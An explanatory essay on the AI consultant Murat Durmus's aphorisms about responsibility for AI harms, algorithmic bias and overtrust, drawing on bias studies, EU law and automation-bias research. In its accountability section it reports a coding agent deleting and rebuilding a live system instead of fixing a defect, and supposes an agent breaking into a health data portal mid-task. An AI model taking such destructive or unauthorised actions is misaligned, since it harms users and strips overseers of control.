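# Murat Durmus on Human Responsibility and the Social Risks of AI

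## Who is Murat Durmus, and what kind of writing are his views found in?

Murat Durmus is a German entrepreneur and writer in Frankfurt am Main. He founded and runs AISOMA, a small company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises other businesses on how to use them. Since 2021 he has also released numerous short books, many of them self-published. Some are programming primers, and others are collections of sayings, essays and philosophical sketches about AI and society. In these collections he returns to the same few worries: who is responsible when a system does harm, how far people should trust a machine, and whether anyone can keep very capable systems under human direction.

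Durmus has expressed much of his thinking on human responsibility and the social risks of AI in pieces of one or two sentences, so readers need to consider how he writes before they can say what he believes.

### The company and the books

Durmus founded AISOMA in July 2017, according to *Murat Durmus*, his profile on Thinkers360, a site for business commentators. The company's data scientists and software developers build predictive models from clients' data. Clutch, a directory of firms for hire, lists it as having two to nine employees, a minimum project size of $5,000 and an hourly rate of $100 to $149. Durmus thus knows AI mainly through firms that apply it, rather than through the laboratories that train the largest models.

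Durmus began writing short articles in late 2019, before his books. They covered hiring, data ethics and explainability, which is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output. Several were reading lists or lists of software tools.

His technical books are also practical. *A Primer to the 42 Most commonly used Machine Learning Algorithms*, which he last updated in January 2023, covers methods by which computers learn patterns from data, from linear regression to the language model GPT-3, with a short piece of Python code for each. *Cognitive Biases* (Durmus, 2022) falls between his technical and reflective work. It catalogues 169 errors in human thinking and adds a chapter on algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a system's outputs that disadvantages some group. He particularly wants people who develop or commission machine learning algorithms to read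 the book.

Durmus's reflective books begin with *The AI Thought Book*, published in March 2021. *Mindful AI* followed in October 2022, with "The AI Thought Book Reloaded" on its title page. *AI is much more than Technology*, another mixture of quotations, essays and articles, came out in March 2023. Apple's bookshop page for *Mindful AI* (2022) also lists a guide to 12 strategies for limiting the harm AI does to daily life, which it dates to 2023. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a small e-book in praise of the human mind, is harder to date. *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower* (Durmus, 2024), published in December, turned to exercises and advice for people who live among algorithms.

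His latest work moves further from technology. *Rumi in the Age of AI* (2025) is about what the 13th-century Persian poet and mystic would have thought of the present. The novel *Library of the Dead* (e-book, April 2026) is about an aging philosopher whose machine reconstructs his self from the underlinings and marginal notes in his books.

### How he builds a book, and why he writes in sayings

*Mindful AI* is the best example of the method. The 202-page book opens with 72 pages of short thoughts under eight headings, including "AI Ethics", "Data & Business" and "Society & Humanity". A brief history of AI comes next, followed by three essays on what AI is and eight articles on subjects such as regulation, employment and machine consciousness. A 30-page list of achievements since 2010 and a glossary fill most of the remaining pages. Durmus kept the eight headings from the 2021 book and added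 most of the articles, so "Reloaded" is an accurate description.

Some pages have very little text. The first has only two sentences, in which Durmus confesses that he has done a terrible thing by demystifying artificial intelligence.

In the preface to *Mindful AI: Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Durmus traces his habit of writing sayings to the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the second-century Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He devoured the book as a boy, and it still inspires him more than 20 years later. He compares quotations to "thought drops" that can give insights "that a hundred books can't". He had not planned to make a book of his own sayings, but friends asked for one and the response on social media persuaded him. His stated aim is to inspire readers or make them look at AI from different angles.

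The comparison with Marcus helps explain why the reasoning behind Durmus's sayings can be hard to find, though Durmus does not mention this. Marcus wrote notes to remind himself of Stoic teachings he had already studied, so a modern reader who finds one abrupt can go to other Stoics for the reasoning. Durmus belongs to no such school and first tried out many of his sayings on strangers scrolling through a feed, so if he leaves out a premise, there is often nowhere else to look for it.

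The short form has advantages. A saying is easy to remember and repeat at work, and a manager who would never read a treatise on causation may stop to consider this one: "The System must ask why one point affects another." Durmus omits the argument for it, but it is easy to supply. Two things can rise and fall together without one causing the other, as ice-cream sales and drownings do in summer. A forecaster can still use ice-cream sales to predict drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent them. The saying therefore holds for systems that guide action but is too strong for systems that only predict, a qualification Durmus leaves readers to work out.

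Other sayings are harder to treat this way. Durmus writes that AI is less like a new wave of technology than like a tsunami, which threatens to flood us "if we are not mindful". He may mean that AI will spread faster than laws and habits can adapt, and that forethought would prevent the damage. But forethought can't stop a tsunami, only help people get to higher ground, so he could equally mean that the flood is inevitable and everyone should prepare. On the same page he calls AI a "transforming" technology as opposed to a revolutionary one, which suggests something slower than a tsunami. In an essay, he would have had to choose between the two descriptions or reconcile them.

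An aphorism like this is good evidence of Durmus's attitude but weak evidence that he holds any particular theory. Readers who fill in the missing steps may arrive at a sound argument, but it is their own rather than his.

Durmus reuses his lines, so a book's date may not show when he first wrote them. The image of quotations as drops of thought was already in the publicity for the 2021 book. He published a remark about philosophy graduates in a February 2020 article, and three years later it became the advertisement for *AI is much more than Technology*. A saying in a 2023 book may therefore record what he thought before ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in November 2022.

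In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Durmus tried a stricter form. The book is subtitled "Wittgenstein Reloaded", after the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and it borrows the decimal numbering that he used in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) to show which remarks comment on which. At 4.3 Durmus predicts that education will come to value wisdom above the accumulation of information, and at 4.3.1 he adds that wisdom "cannot be downloaded; it must be lived and experienced". The numbering suggests a chain of reasoning, but 4.3.1 is a second assertion and gives someone who doubted the first no new reason to accept it.

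He also collects other people's sayings, but he is not strict about their sources. *Inside Alan Turing* (Durmus, 2022) gathers quotations attributed to the British mathematician who helped found computer science, and numbers them in binary. Many have no source. The first, about people of whom no one imagines anything, and a later one, on why people like violence, come from the script of *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film about Turing.

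### Is AI a branch of philosophy?

Durmus makes his boldest general claim near the start of *Mindful AI*, where he writes that "AI is a branch of philosophy and not of computer science." He gives no reason for it. It is the first item in a short list that ends with the claim that AI accelerates evolution. In the same chapter he calls the field "highly interdisciplinary", which is hard to reconcile with assigning it to a single discipline.

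The claim is false as a description of the daily work of people who build AI. Durmus's own primer is enough to refute it, because the 42 algorithms it covers are mathematics and code. The philosophy chapter of *Mindful AI* is also only four pages long.

He might mean that AI began with a philosophical question, and there is some support for this. Turing published his famous paper on machine intelligence in *Mind*, a philosophy journal, in 1950, and Durmus discusses the old puzzles in his essay on duplication versus simulation and his article on whether AI can be conscious. But the lines Durmus collects include Turing's verdict that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and Turing replaced that question with a practical test. A field's origin also does not settle where it belongs now, since physics grew out of philosophy too.

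A third reading, about priorities, has the most support in his own words. Durmus finds it disturbing that technology is far ahead of its "ethical & philosophical interpretations". In the 2020 article, which Thinkers360 lists, he predicted high demand for graduates in philosophy and ethics who could examine AI-related processes "through a human lens". *The AI Thought Book Quotes*, a page of his sayings on the book-rating site Goodreads, includes the remark that "You can't do AI-Ethics without Ethics." If a company builds software to rank job applicants, its engineers can measure how often the ranking agrees with past hiring decisions, but they cannot determine by measurement whether those decisions were fair or whether an applicant deserves to have a person look at the file. If Durmus means that questions like these now matter most, his claim is defensible, though much weaker than the sentence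 he wrote.

### A seller of AI who criticises it

Durmus earns money from the technology he warns about, and his articles reflect both roles. On 21 February 2020 he wrote that businesses without even a plan for big data analytics would be unable to hold their market position. The next day he published a piece on whether companies need a chief AI-ethics officer.

Durmus's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, particularly those about what companies need, but not to dismiss them. A consultant gains when clients feel that AI is both unavoidable and risky, because they will pay for help on either count. In a 2019 interview he praised AI as a cloud service but warned customers against depending too much on the provider. The warning may be sound, but it is also good for business, since his company, AISOMA, advertises "vendor neutral" advice. But he has also criticized the kind of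 products his company works with. In October 2020 he called deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, inefficient, comparing it to a sledgehammer for cracking nuts.

Ratings and reader counts suggest that his audience is small. On Goodreads, *The AI Thought Book* has six ratings and no reviews. *Mindful AI* (Durmus, 2022) has seven ratings, four of them five stars, and one review of a few words. The critical thinking book has two ratings. Leanpub, a bookselling site, lists 80 readers for the primer on algorithms. These figures leave out people who know him only from LinkedIn, where he posts his work, and they don't measure quality, but they make it hard to argue that his books have shaped the wider debate about AI.

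Much of Durmus's work is freely available. He released *Cognitive Biases* under a Creative Commons licence, which lets people copy and share it, and he tells readers in the book not to feel bad about downloading it for free. He put the fourth chapter of *Beyond the Algorithm* on LinkedIn. *Mindful AI* and the Turing book have free samples, and the Goodreads page for *The AI Thought Book* has nine sayings. For *AI is much more than Technology*, the critical thinking book, the Rumi book and the novel, the public material is mostly publishers' descriptions, which show what each book is meant to offer but little about how Durmus argues in it.

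### Three words for answering for harm

The sales description of *Mindful AI* explains "mindful AI" as building systems with awareness of their ethical and social implications. It lists accountability among the things a developer should consider but doesn't define it. Accountability, responsibility and liability are near synonyms in everyday speech, so they need to be distinguished before anyone can say what Durmus asks for.

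Responsibility means having a duty over an outcome, or deserving praise or blame for it. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

A bakery sells a cake labelled "nut-free". The baker has run out of wheat flour, uses ground almonds instead and forgets to change the label, and a customer with an allergy ends up in hospital. The baker is responsible, because checking the label was the baker's job and the lapse deserves blame. The shop's manager is accountable to the food inspector, who can demand an explanation and close the kitchen. The company that owns the bakery may be liable for the customer's medical costs, even if its directors did nothing wrong and didn't know about the cake. The next cake may be no safer if the company compensates the customer but nobody explains the mistake to the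 inspector.

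## Who does Durmus think must answer for biased or harmful AI?

Durmus appears to think that people must answer for what AI systems do, though his remarks leave open which people. He addresses the question most directly when he writes about bias.

### Biased people and biased algorithms

In *Mindful AI*, Durmus writes that biased politicians, managers and institutions "are already wreaking havoc", as are a growing number of biased algorithms. Society can try to educate prejudiced people and repair the algorithms, but he thinks it has achieved nothing so far: "We replace one evil with another." Suppose a bank's loan officers turn down too many applicants from one part of town. If the bank trains a model on their past decisions and lets it decide instead, the model will more quickly turn down much the same applicants.

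Durmus had put the point more strongly in the 2021 book, where he told readers to fear "racist" algorithms rather than racist people, because the algorithms "have no conscience and are much more effective". Effectiveness is the better reason. A prejudiced loan officer might see a few hundred applicants a year, while one model can score everybody who applies to the bank. Conscience is the weaker reason because it restrains only people who realise they are doing wrong, and many biased people, such as a loan officer with an implicit bias, don't. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics and regulation, argues that implicit bias in people and bias in AI are the same thing, because generative systems transcribe associations already embedded in human language. InfoQ covered her talk in *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026).

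Durmus also credits algorithms with an advantage over people because they "do not take the whole thing personally". This is compatible with the warning about conscience. A manager who hears that his hiring is biased may take offence and defend it, whereas a model has no pride to protect, but also no scruples that might make it stop. A biased algorithm is therefore more dangerous than a biased person while nobody is checking it, and easier to correct once somebody does. Durmus does not connect the two remarks himself, nor does he mention that the company that owns the model has both pride and money at stake and can resist the correction.

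### The hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case of algorithmic bias in medicine supports both remarks. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). Joel Bervell, who interviews Obermeyer in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, explains that American health systems were using commercial software to identify patients with complex health needs. The software gave each patient a risk score, and anyone above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for a programme of extra care.

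The developers had left race out of the inputs and built the software to predict each patient's cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients in the United States have had worse access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the threshold for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

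The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They got this figure from a simulation in which they swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill. The Tech4Humanity Lab's *Addressing Bias in AI Healthcare* overstates the effect of replacing cost with direct measures of health by attributing the whole rise to that change. When the researchers trained new models, one that predicted chronic illnesses put nearly twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group as one that predicted cost. They then worked with the manufacturer on a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84%.

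That is hard to reconcile with Durmus's claim that nothing has been achieved, but it fits his remark about algorithms and their egos. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Obermeyer's co-authors, drew a similar lesson in a 2019 *New York Times* article headlined "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People." The software did not have to be persuaded to change, but someone had to check it for bias, and it was already in wide use when the researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

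The case also illustrates one of Durmus's vaguer sayings, that explainability is one thing and "interpreting it rightly (for the good of society), is another". A hospital could have had an accurate explanation of the score, namely that it predicted cost, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. The mistake was to read predicted cost as medical need, and no explanation of the model's inner workings would have corrected that.

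The publicity did not lead every hospital to check for bias. Michigan Public (2023) reported that hospitals and researchers had formed national coalitions to write "playbooks" against it. But when the researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centres in 2022, only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting machine learning algorithms. Nong found that whether they did so tended to depend on whether a particular leader happened to care about racial inequity.

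### Does a diverse team build a fairer system?

Durmus's favourite remedy for bias is team diversity, which he calls the easiest way to reduce it and "one of the most effective". In *Mindful AI*, he adds that varied data sets are not enough and that the team should be more diverse too. He means diversity of academic training as well as background. In his reading list *A Selection of Valuable Resources around AI*, he quotes his own call for more people with machine learning skills who come from the human, social, life or environmental sciences.

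Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested part of this in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020). They asked about 400 AI engineers to write algorithms that predicted people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned some engineers to receive better training data, and some to receive reminders about bias or technical advice on dealing with it. The researchers then examined 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real results they knew.

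Most of the bias came from the training data. Better data helped directly, and about a third of the benefit came because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This suggests that hiring a more varied team without improving the data would not make each engineer's predictions much fairer.

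One result does favour Durmus. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. This benefit came from combining people's work and is narrower than the one he promises. The engineers worked separately, so the experiment could not show whether a colleague with different experience would have questioned the data.

A later case from Duke University suggests why that might matter. A team there was developing an AI system to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. Mark Sendak, a member of the team, told Michigan Public that they had overlooked a delay affecting Hispanic children. The system could have wrongly learned from the data that these children develop sepsis more slowly, which could be fatal. The team didn't know enough about how the hospital treated Hispanic families. A more diverse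 team might have known, but a less diverse one might also have found out by asking the right nurse. "Easiest" may be fair, but "one of the most effective" goes beyond the evidence, and Durmus would do better to put data first.

### Guidelines and ethics officers

Durmus also wants "clear and uniform ethical guidelines that must be put into practice". He doesn't say what they should contain, but Nong's interviews show why it makes sense for them to be uniform. If checking for bias depends on the conscience of whoever runs a hospital, patients at the next hospital may have no protection. Putting the guidelines into practice is harder, because someone has to inspect the work and be able to stop it. That is presumably the role of regulation, and one of the articles in *Mindful AI* is titled "Why we need to Regulate the use of AI Technologies".

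He has also written more than once about whether companies need a chief AI ethics officer. His February 2020 article began with the spread of AI ethics beyond universities. According to Thinkers360, he published a piece under the same title in April 2021, which began with the commercial pressure on companies to adopt machine learning. Later that year, in *Why you should hire a chief AI ethics officer*, Minevich and Rossi (2021) argued that the role was already becoming more common at leading enterprises. They saw the officer as someone who would put a company's values into practice across its divisions.

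A title alone gives such an officer little power. Specialists who spoke to Computer Weekly said the role needs access to projects at the design stage and enough seniority to influence them. One of them, Polavarapu, wanted the officer to report to the chief executive, the risk committee or the board, and to have authority to pause any model that threatens fairness or safety. Accountability requires someone who can impose consequences. An officer who can only advise gives the company someone to blame after an accident but does not constrain the product team.

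### From "no conscience" to "people must answer"

The remedies all assume that people carry the duty to prevent harm. Durmus's remarks suggest an argument for this, which runs as follows:

1. Algorithms have no conscience.
2. Only a being with a conscience, or something like it, can owe a duty or deserve blame.
3. People design algorithms and decide where to use them.
4. Therefore the duty, and the blame for neglecting it, falls on those people.

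Durmus states the first premise, and he implies the third when he writes that biased algorithms "have been designed". The second premise and the conclusion are inferences from what he says. *Beyond the Algorithm* comes near the conclusion when it describes AI as "a partner on the human journey, not a leader", but that line is about who should be in charge and leaves open who pays or apologises when something goes wrong. His reading list recommends a guide for data scientists with the principle "Maintain accountability and oversight", but statisticians and actuaries wrote that guide, not Durmus.

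Other writers defend the second premise. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, argues that we have handed grave responsibilities to algorithms that are "incapable of responsibility". Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles it has endorsed. A company that blames an accident on its system's "autonomous" behaviour is exploiting the engineers' meaning to suggest the philosophers' meaning.

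In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias attacked the argument's last step. Normally we blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A system that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways neither its makers nor its users could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame them for that behaviour, and it makes no sense to blame the machine, so there may be nobody to blame. On this view, premises 1 to 3 can all be true while the conclusion is false.

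One reply is based on negligence. The owner of an untrained dog is at fault for leaving the gate open, because the owner can predict that the dog may bite somebody, even without knowing whom. A company that releases a system it cannot predict has likewise made a choice it can answer for. By the same logic, Bryson's rule is that developers should not deliver a product if they can't tell whether its outputs are acceptable. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that it is a mistake to picture such machines as acting alone, since they usually pursue goals that people have set and do so under human supervision.

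The dispute is about how much a person must foresee to be blamed for a harm. Matthias is right that gaps in responsibility will be common if the person must foresee the particular harm, but most of those gaps disappear if it is enough to foresee a serious risk of that general kind. We already apply the second standard to dogs, drugs and dams, and it is hard to see why software should get an easier one. A small gap remains, because a careful company may test a system thoroughly and still cause an accident that no reasonable person would have expected. The law can then make the company compensate the victims, although nobody deserves blame.

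Bryson is also more specific than Durmus about who should answer. She thinks some people put too much responsibility on programmers, as if each had a personal obligation like a doctor's. A programmer who sees something wrong may have a moral duty to report it, but she told InfoQ that liability and obligations "ultimately lie in the hands of the entire company". She compares the company to a carmaker, which must answer to its customers for a faulty part and can then try to recover its costs from the supplier.

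A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani note that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, one cause and a tribunal ready to hear it. They contrast it with an outage at Amazon in December 2025, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a live system instead of repairing a defect. Customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the failure to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover the agent. Under Bryson's principle, the question of responsibility would return to Amazon, because it wrote the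 rule.

### If an agent broke into a health database

To see how these positions differ in practice, suppose a company's AI agent, while working on another task, breaks into the data portal of a public health insurance scheme. The agent copies a few records and nobody loses money, but the company waits three months to tell the government.

Liability may be small here because there is little loss to compensate, but the failure of accountability is much more serious. The company owed the government an explanation, and the government did not know about the breach for three months. The government is accountable to the patients whose data it holds, and during that time it could not tell them what had happened.

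Responsibility is harder to settle. Matthias could say that no engineer foresaw that the agent would enter this particular portal. Someone arguing negligence could reply that the company chose what the agent could reach and how closely anyone watched it. After the Kiro outage, the company could hardly claim it had no warning that agents may take drastic steps nobody asked for. Bryson would start with the company. Durmus's remarks place responsibility on people in general, which rules out blaming the agent but would leave the government without a specific person or company to contact.

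### What European law now requires

Durmus works in Germany, and the European Union law that comes closest to the uniform rules he requests is the AI Act of 2024. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must design them so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, Medsker and Virmani report that an amending package called the Digital Omnibus has delayed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028.

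They also doubt that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard in most current systems. The reviewer needs to know why the system proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse it, and needs time to consider both. The system must also be designed so that a refusal takes effect. Without these conditions, the reviewer provides "a checkbox" and a convenient person to blame. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, makes the problem worse.

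The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. People injured by defective software will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases involving AI.

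The withdrawal matters most for discrimination, the harm that worries Durmus. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination as such. An applicant who is denied a job because of a biased ranking must rely on equality and data protection law. Data protection law gives people a right to learn how a fully automated decision about them was made, but the applicant may still have to work out what was wrong with the ranking before a court will act.

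## Why does Durmus warn against trusting AI too much?

Durmus warns mostly about what happens to people who stop questioning, and less about the machines' mistakes. In 2024 he wrote that the ability to think critically had never been "more at risk". A human reviewer who approves whatever the machine recommends protects nobody, so the guidelines and ethics officers that Durmus wants will work only if people remain willing and able to disagree with a system.

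### "Not a luxury but a duty"

In his description of *Critical Thinking is Your Superpower*, Durmus writes that we live in "an age of instant answers", where convenience often replaces depth and people prize certainty over curiosity. He argues that to thrive in this age we have to "ask better questions, doubt with purpose, and embrace complexity", and he therefore considers critical thinking a duty rather than a luxury.

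He doesn't explain how an answer can displace a question, but an example helps. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit. Reading three websites takes longer than asking a chatbot, but she will probably notice that they disagree and that the rule depends on when she signed the contract, so she will know what to ask next. If a chatbot just tells her "yes", she may never learn that the date matters.

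Durmus also doesn't say to whom we owe the duty. The philosopher William Clifford gave one answer in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought the owner was guilty even if the ship arrived safely, because he had no right to believe in it on the evidence he had. A loan officer who signs off a model's refusals without reading them is in a similar position, but someone who asks a chatbot for a muffin recipe isn't, because a mistake would only spoil the muffins. The duty is plausible where a mistake would harm other people, but following it every time we use AI would take too much time.

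The book is short, at 139 pages in the Kindle edition. It offers a framework for critical thinking, with exercises and tests, some philosophy and a brief history of the subject. Durmus promises "actionable steps" for making decisions at work and in relationships, and for resisting misinformation and echo chambers. His most useful public instruction is to doubt "with purpose". For example, a nurse who doesn't have time to query every prescription can still query a dose that looks wrong for the patient's weight.

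Durmus was more cheerful about AI and human thinking in 2021, when he joked that the most promising use of AI was ["Fighting Natural Stupidity with Artificial Intelligence"]. The joke is compatible with his warning if AI helps people who question it and harms those who don't. Vivienne Ming, a machine learning expert whom UC San Diego profiled, holds roughly this view. She argues that passive use can erode reasoning over time, while people who challenge AI can outperform both humans and AI working alone.

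### A partner that doesn't lead

In the fourth chapter of *Beyond the Algorithm*, Durmus describes the future he hopes for, a "renaissance of human consciousness". He writes that a reawakening of mental autonomy will balance our dependence on AI (4.1) and that this is not a rejection of technology (4.1.1), so he expects the dependence to continue. He also writes that curiosity without instant answers leads to "deeper questions and more profound discoveries" (4.2.1). He praises conversation and slow thought, and wants progress to include the enrichment of human existence as well as technical advances.

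Some of the propositions are weak. At 4.6.1, Durmus describes uncertainty as "a mystery to be embraced", which is poor advice for a doctor with an unclear scan. Proposition 4.10 echoes the end of the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein tells us to be silent about what we cannot speak of. Durmus includes the journey of the human soul among these things, but contradicts himself by discussing it at 4.10.1.

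Durmus's most practical idea is that AI should be a partner and not a leader (4.8). It should enhance human capabilities without replacing them (4.8.1), but many cases remain unclear. If a doctor reads a machine's diagnosis, finds it convincing and signs it, the machine may have either enhanced the doctor's judgment or replaced it. One possible test is whether the doctor could have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

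Durmus also says that wisdom must be "lived and experienced." If good judgment comes from practice, including making mistakes, then people who leave routine cases to AI lose that practice. A junior lawyer who never drafts a contract may not know which clauses to worry about in one drafted by AI. On this reading, experienced people would resist bad AI advice better than beginners, and heavy users would get worse at working without AI. Researchers have tested both predictions.

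### Do people think less when they use AI?

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. The respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in about 60% of them. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves.

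This fits Durmus's warning, but the survey can't show that trust in AI makes people think less. People may trust the tool most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The figures are also self-reported, and people who have stopped checking answers may misjudge how much they check.

In an experiment for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp sensors to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

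Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which the researchers swapped the conditions. Seven of the nine who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it failed the quotation test, compared with one of the nine who had started without tools and now used ChatGPT. This supports doing one's own thinking first, but with nine people in each group, a few unusual participants could change the result.

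The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) cites the study to argue that outsourcing thought to AI leads to "a slow hollowing-out" of our faculties. The experiment does not support such a drastic claim. Low brain activity during a task may only mean that the task was easy, and forgetting a text one barely wrote is not a sign of damaged memory. Kosmyna and her colleagues asked journalists not to say that ChatGPT makes people "dumb".

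The evidence on automation bias is stronger, because researchers can plant errors and count how often people accept them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience protected them somewhat, as Durmus's remark about wisdom would suggest, but they still misclassified more than half of the cases with bad advice.

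A trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), gives some reason to doubt that training in critical thinking would help. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85%.

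No group worked without AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice. There were also no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. But doctors who had recently studied the problem still did worse when the advice was wrong, so expecting much more from a book of exercises would be unwise. A hospital could also require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. They might still change a correct answer to a wrong one, but they would at least notice the disagreement.

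### Freed attention or lost skill?

A good reply to Durmus is that people have always handed mental work to tools, and often gained from it. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, and a commentary in Fortune (2025) counts even tilting one's head to see a picture better as an example. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful. He may have been right, but few of us would give up writing for a better memory.

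Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found direct evidence that offloading can free mental capacity for other things. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), people studied one computer file and then a second. Those who saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. Lee's respondents described something similar at work, where their effort moved from gathering information to checking it and from doing a task to overseeing it.

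But people don't always spend the saved effort on something harder. Duke University's *AI Ethics Learning Toolkit* describes research in which students who used language models had a lighter mental load than those who used ordinary search, but their reasoning and arguments were weaker.

To tell whether the tool has freed people's attention or weakened their skills, researchers need to measure how well people do with the tool, how well they later do the same task without it, and whether they get better at the harder work the tool was supposed to let them focus on. They also need a comparison group that never had the tool.

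Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey for *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one. On the exam, without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers, largely removed the harm. This is the best evidence for Durmus's complaint about instant answers, and it also suggests that the remedy may depend as much on the tool's design as on the user's character.

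Experts can also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, the importance of that loss depends on how often they will have to work without the AI. But when people rely on a skill to catch an AI's errors, they need it every day, even with the AI available.

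None of these studies shows that people put the freed attention into harder work and that this improved the work over months or years. Until one does, the optimists are assuming that people will spend their time this way.

### Can a machine only simulate a mind?

Unlike calculators and notebooks, chatbots talk like people. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* raises the possibility that simulated understanding makes users trust a system faster and feel less need to reason for themselves. That would be an effect of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as understanding, feeling or intention to nonhuman things.

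Durmus does not explicitly warn against anthropomorphism in his public sayings. He comes closest when he remarks that AI fires many people's imagination: ["Unfortunately, also that of the foolish."] He also denies that algorithms have a conscience or an ego. *Mindful AI* includes his essay "Duplication versus Simulation" and his two-page article "Can AI have a consciousness?", but his answer to that question is not clear from the titles or his sayings.

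The contrast between duplication and simulation appears in the work of the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules for matching symbols to produce answers that look like a fluent speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concluded that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot give it real understanding.

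Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. The disagreement is partly about whether thinking is more like a storm or like addition. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. Searle is right if understanding is like a storm, but if it is like addition, a good enough simulation of understanding does understand.

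Consciousness raises a similar problem. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, and that even building AI that seems conscious is a bad idea. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, discusses an argument from mimicry, which holds that if engineers build a system to reproduce the outward signs of a mind, those signs are poor evidence of a mind, because the system would show them whether or not it had one.

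The argument from mimicry is useful even to people who have no interest in consciousness. When a human adviser talks fluently about tax law, the fluency is some evidence that they have studied it, but a chatbot can be equally fluent about a rule it has invented. Trust in a system should depend on its record on the kind of question at hand, not on whether it has a mind, since a pocket calculator understands nothing and is nearly always right.

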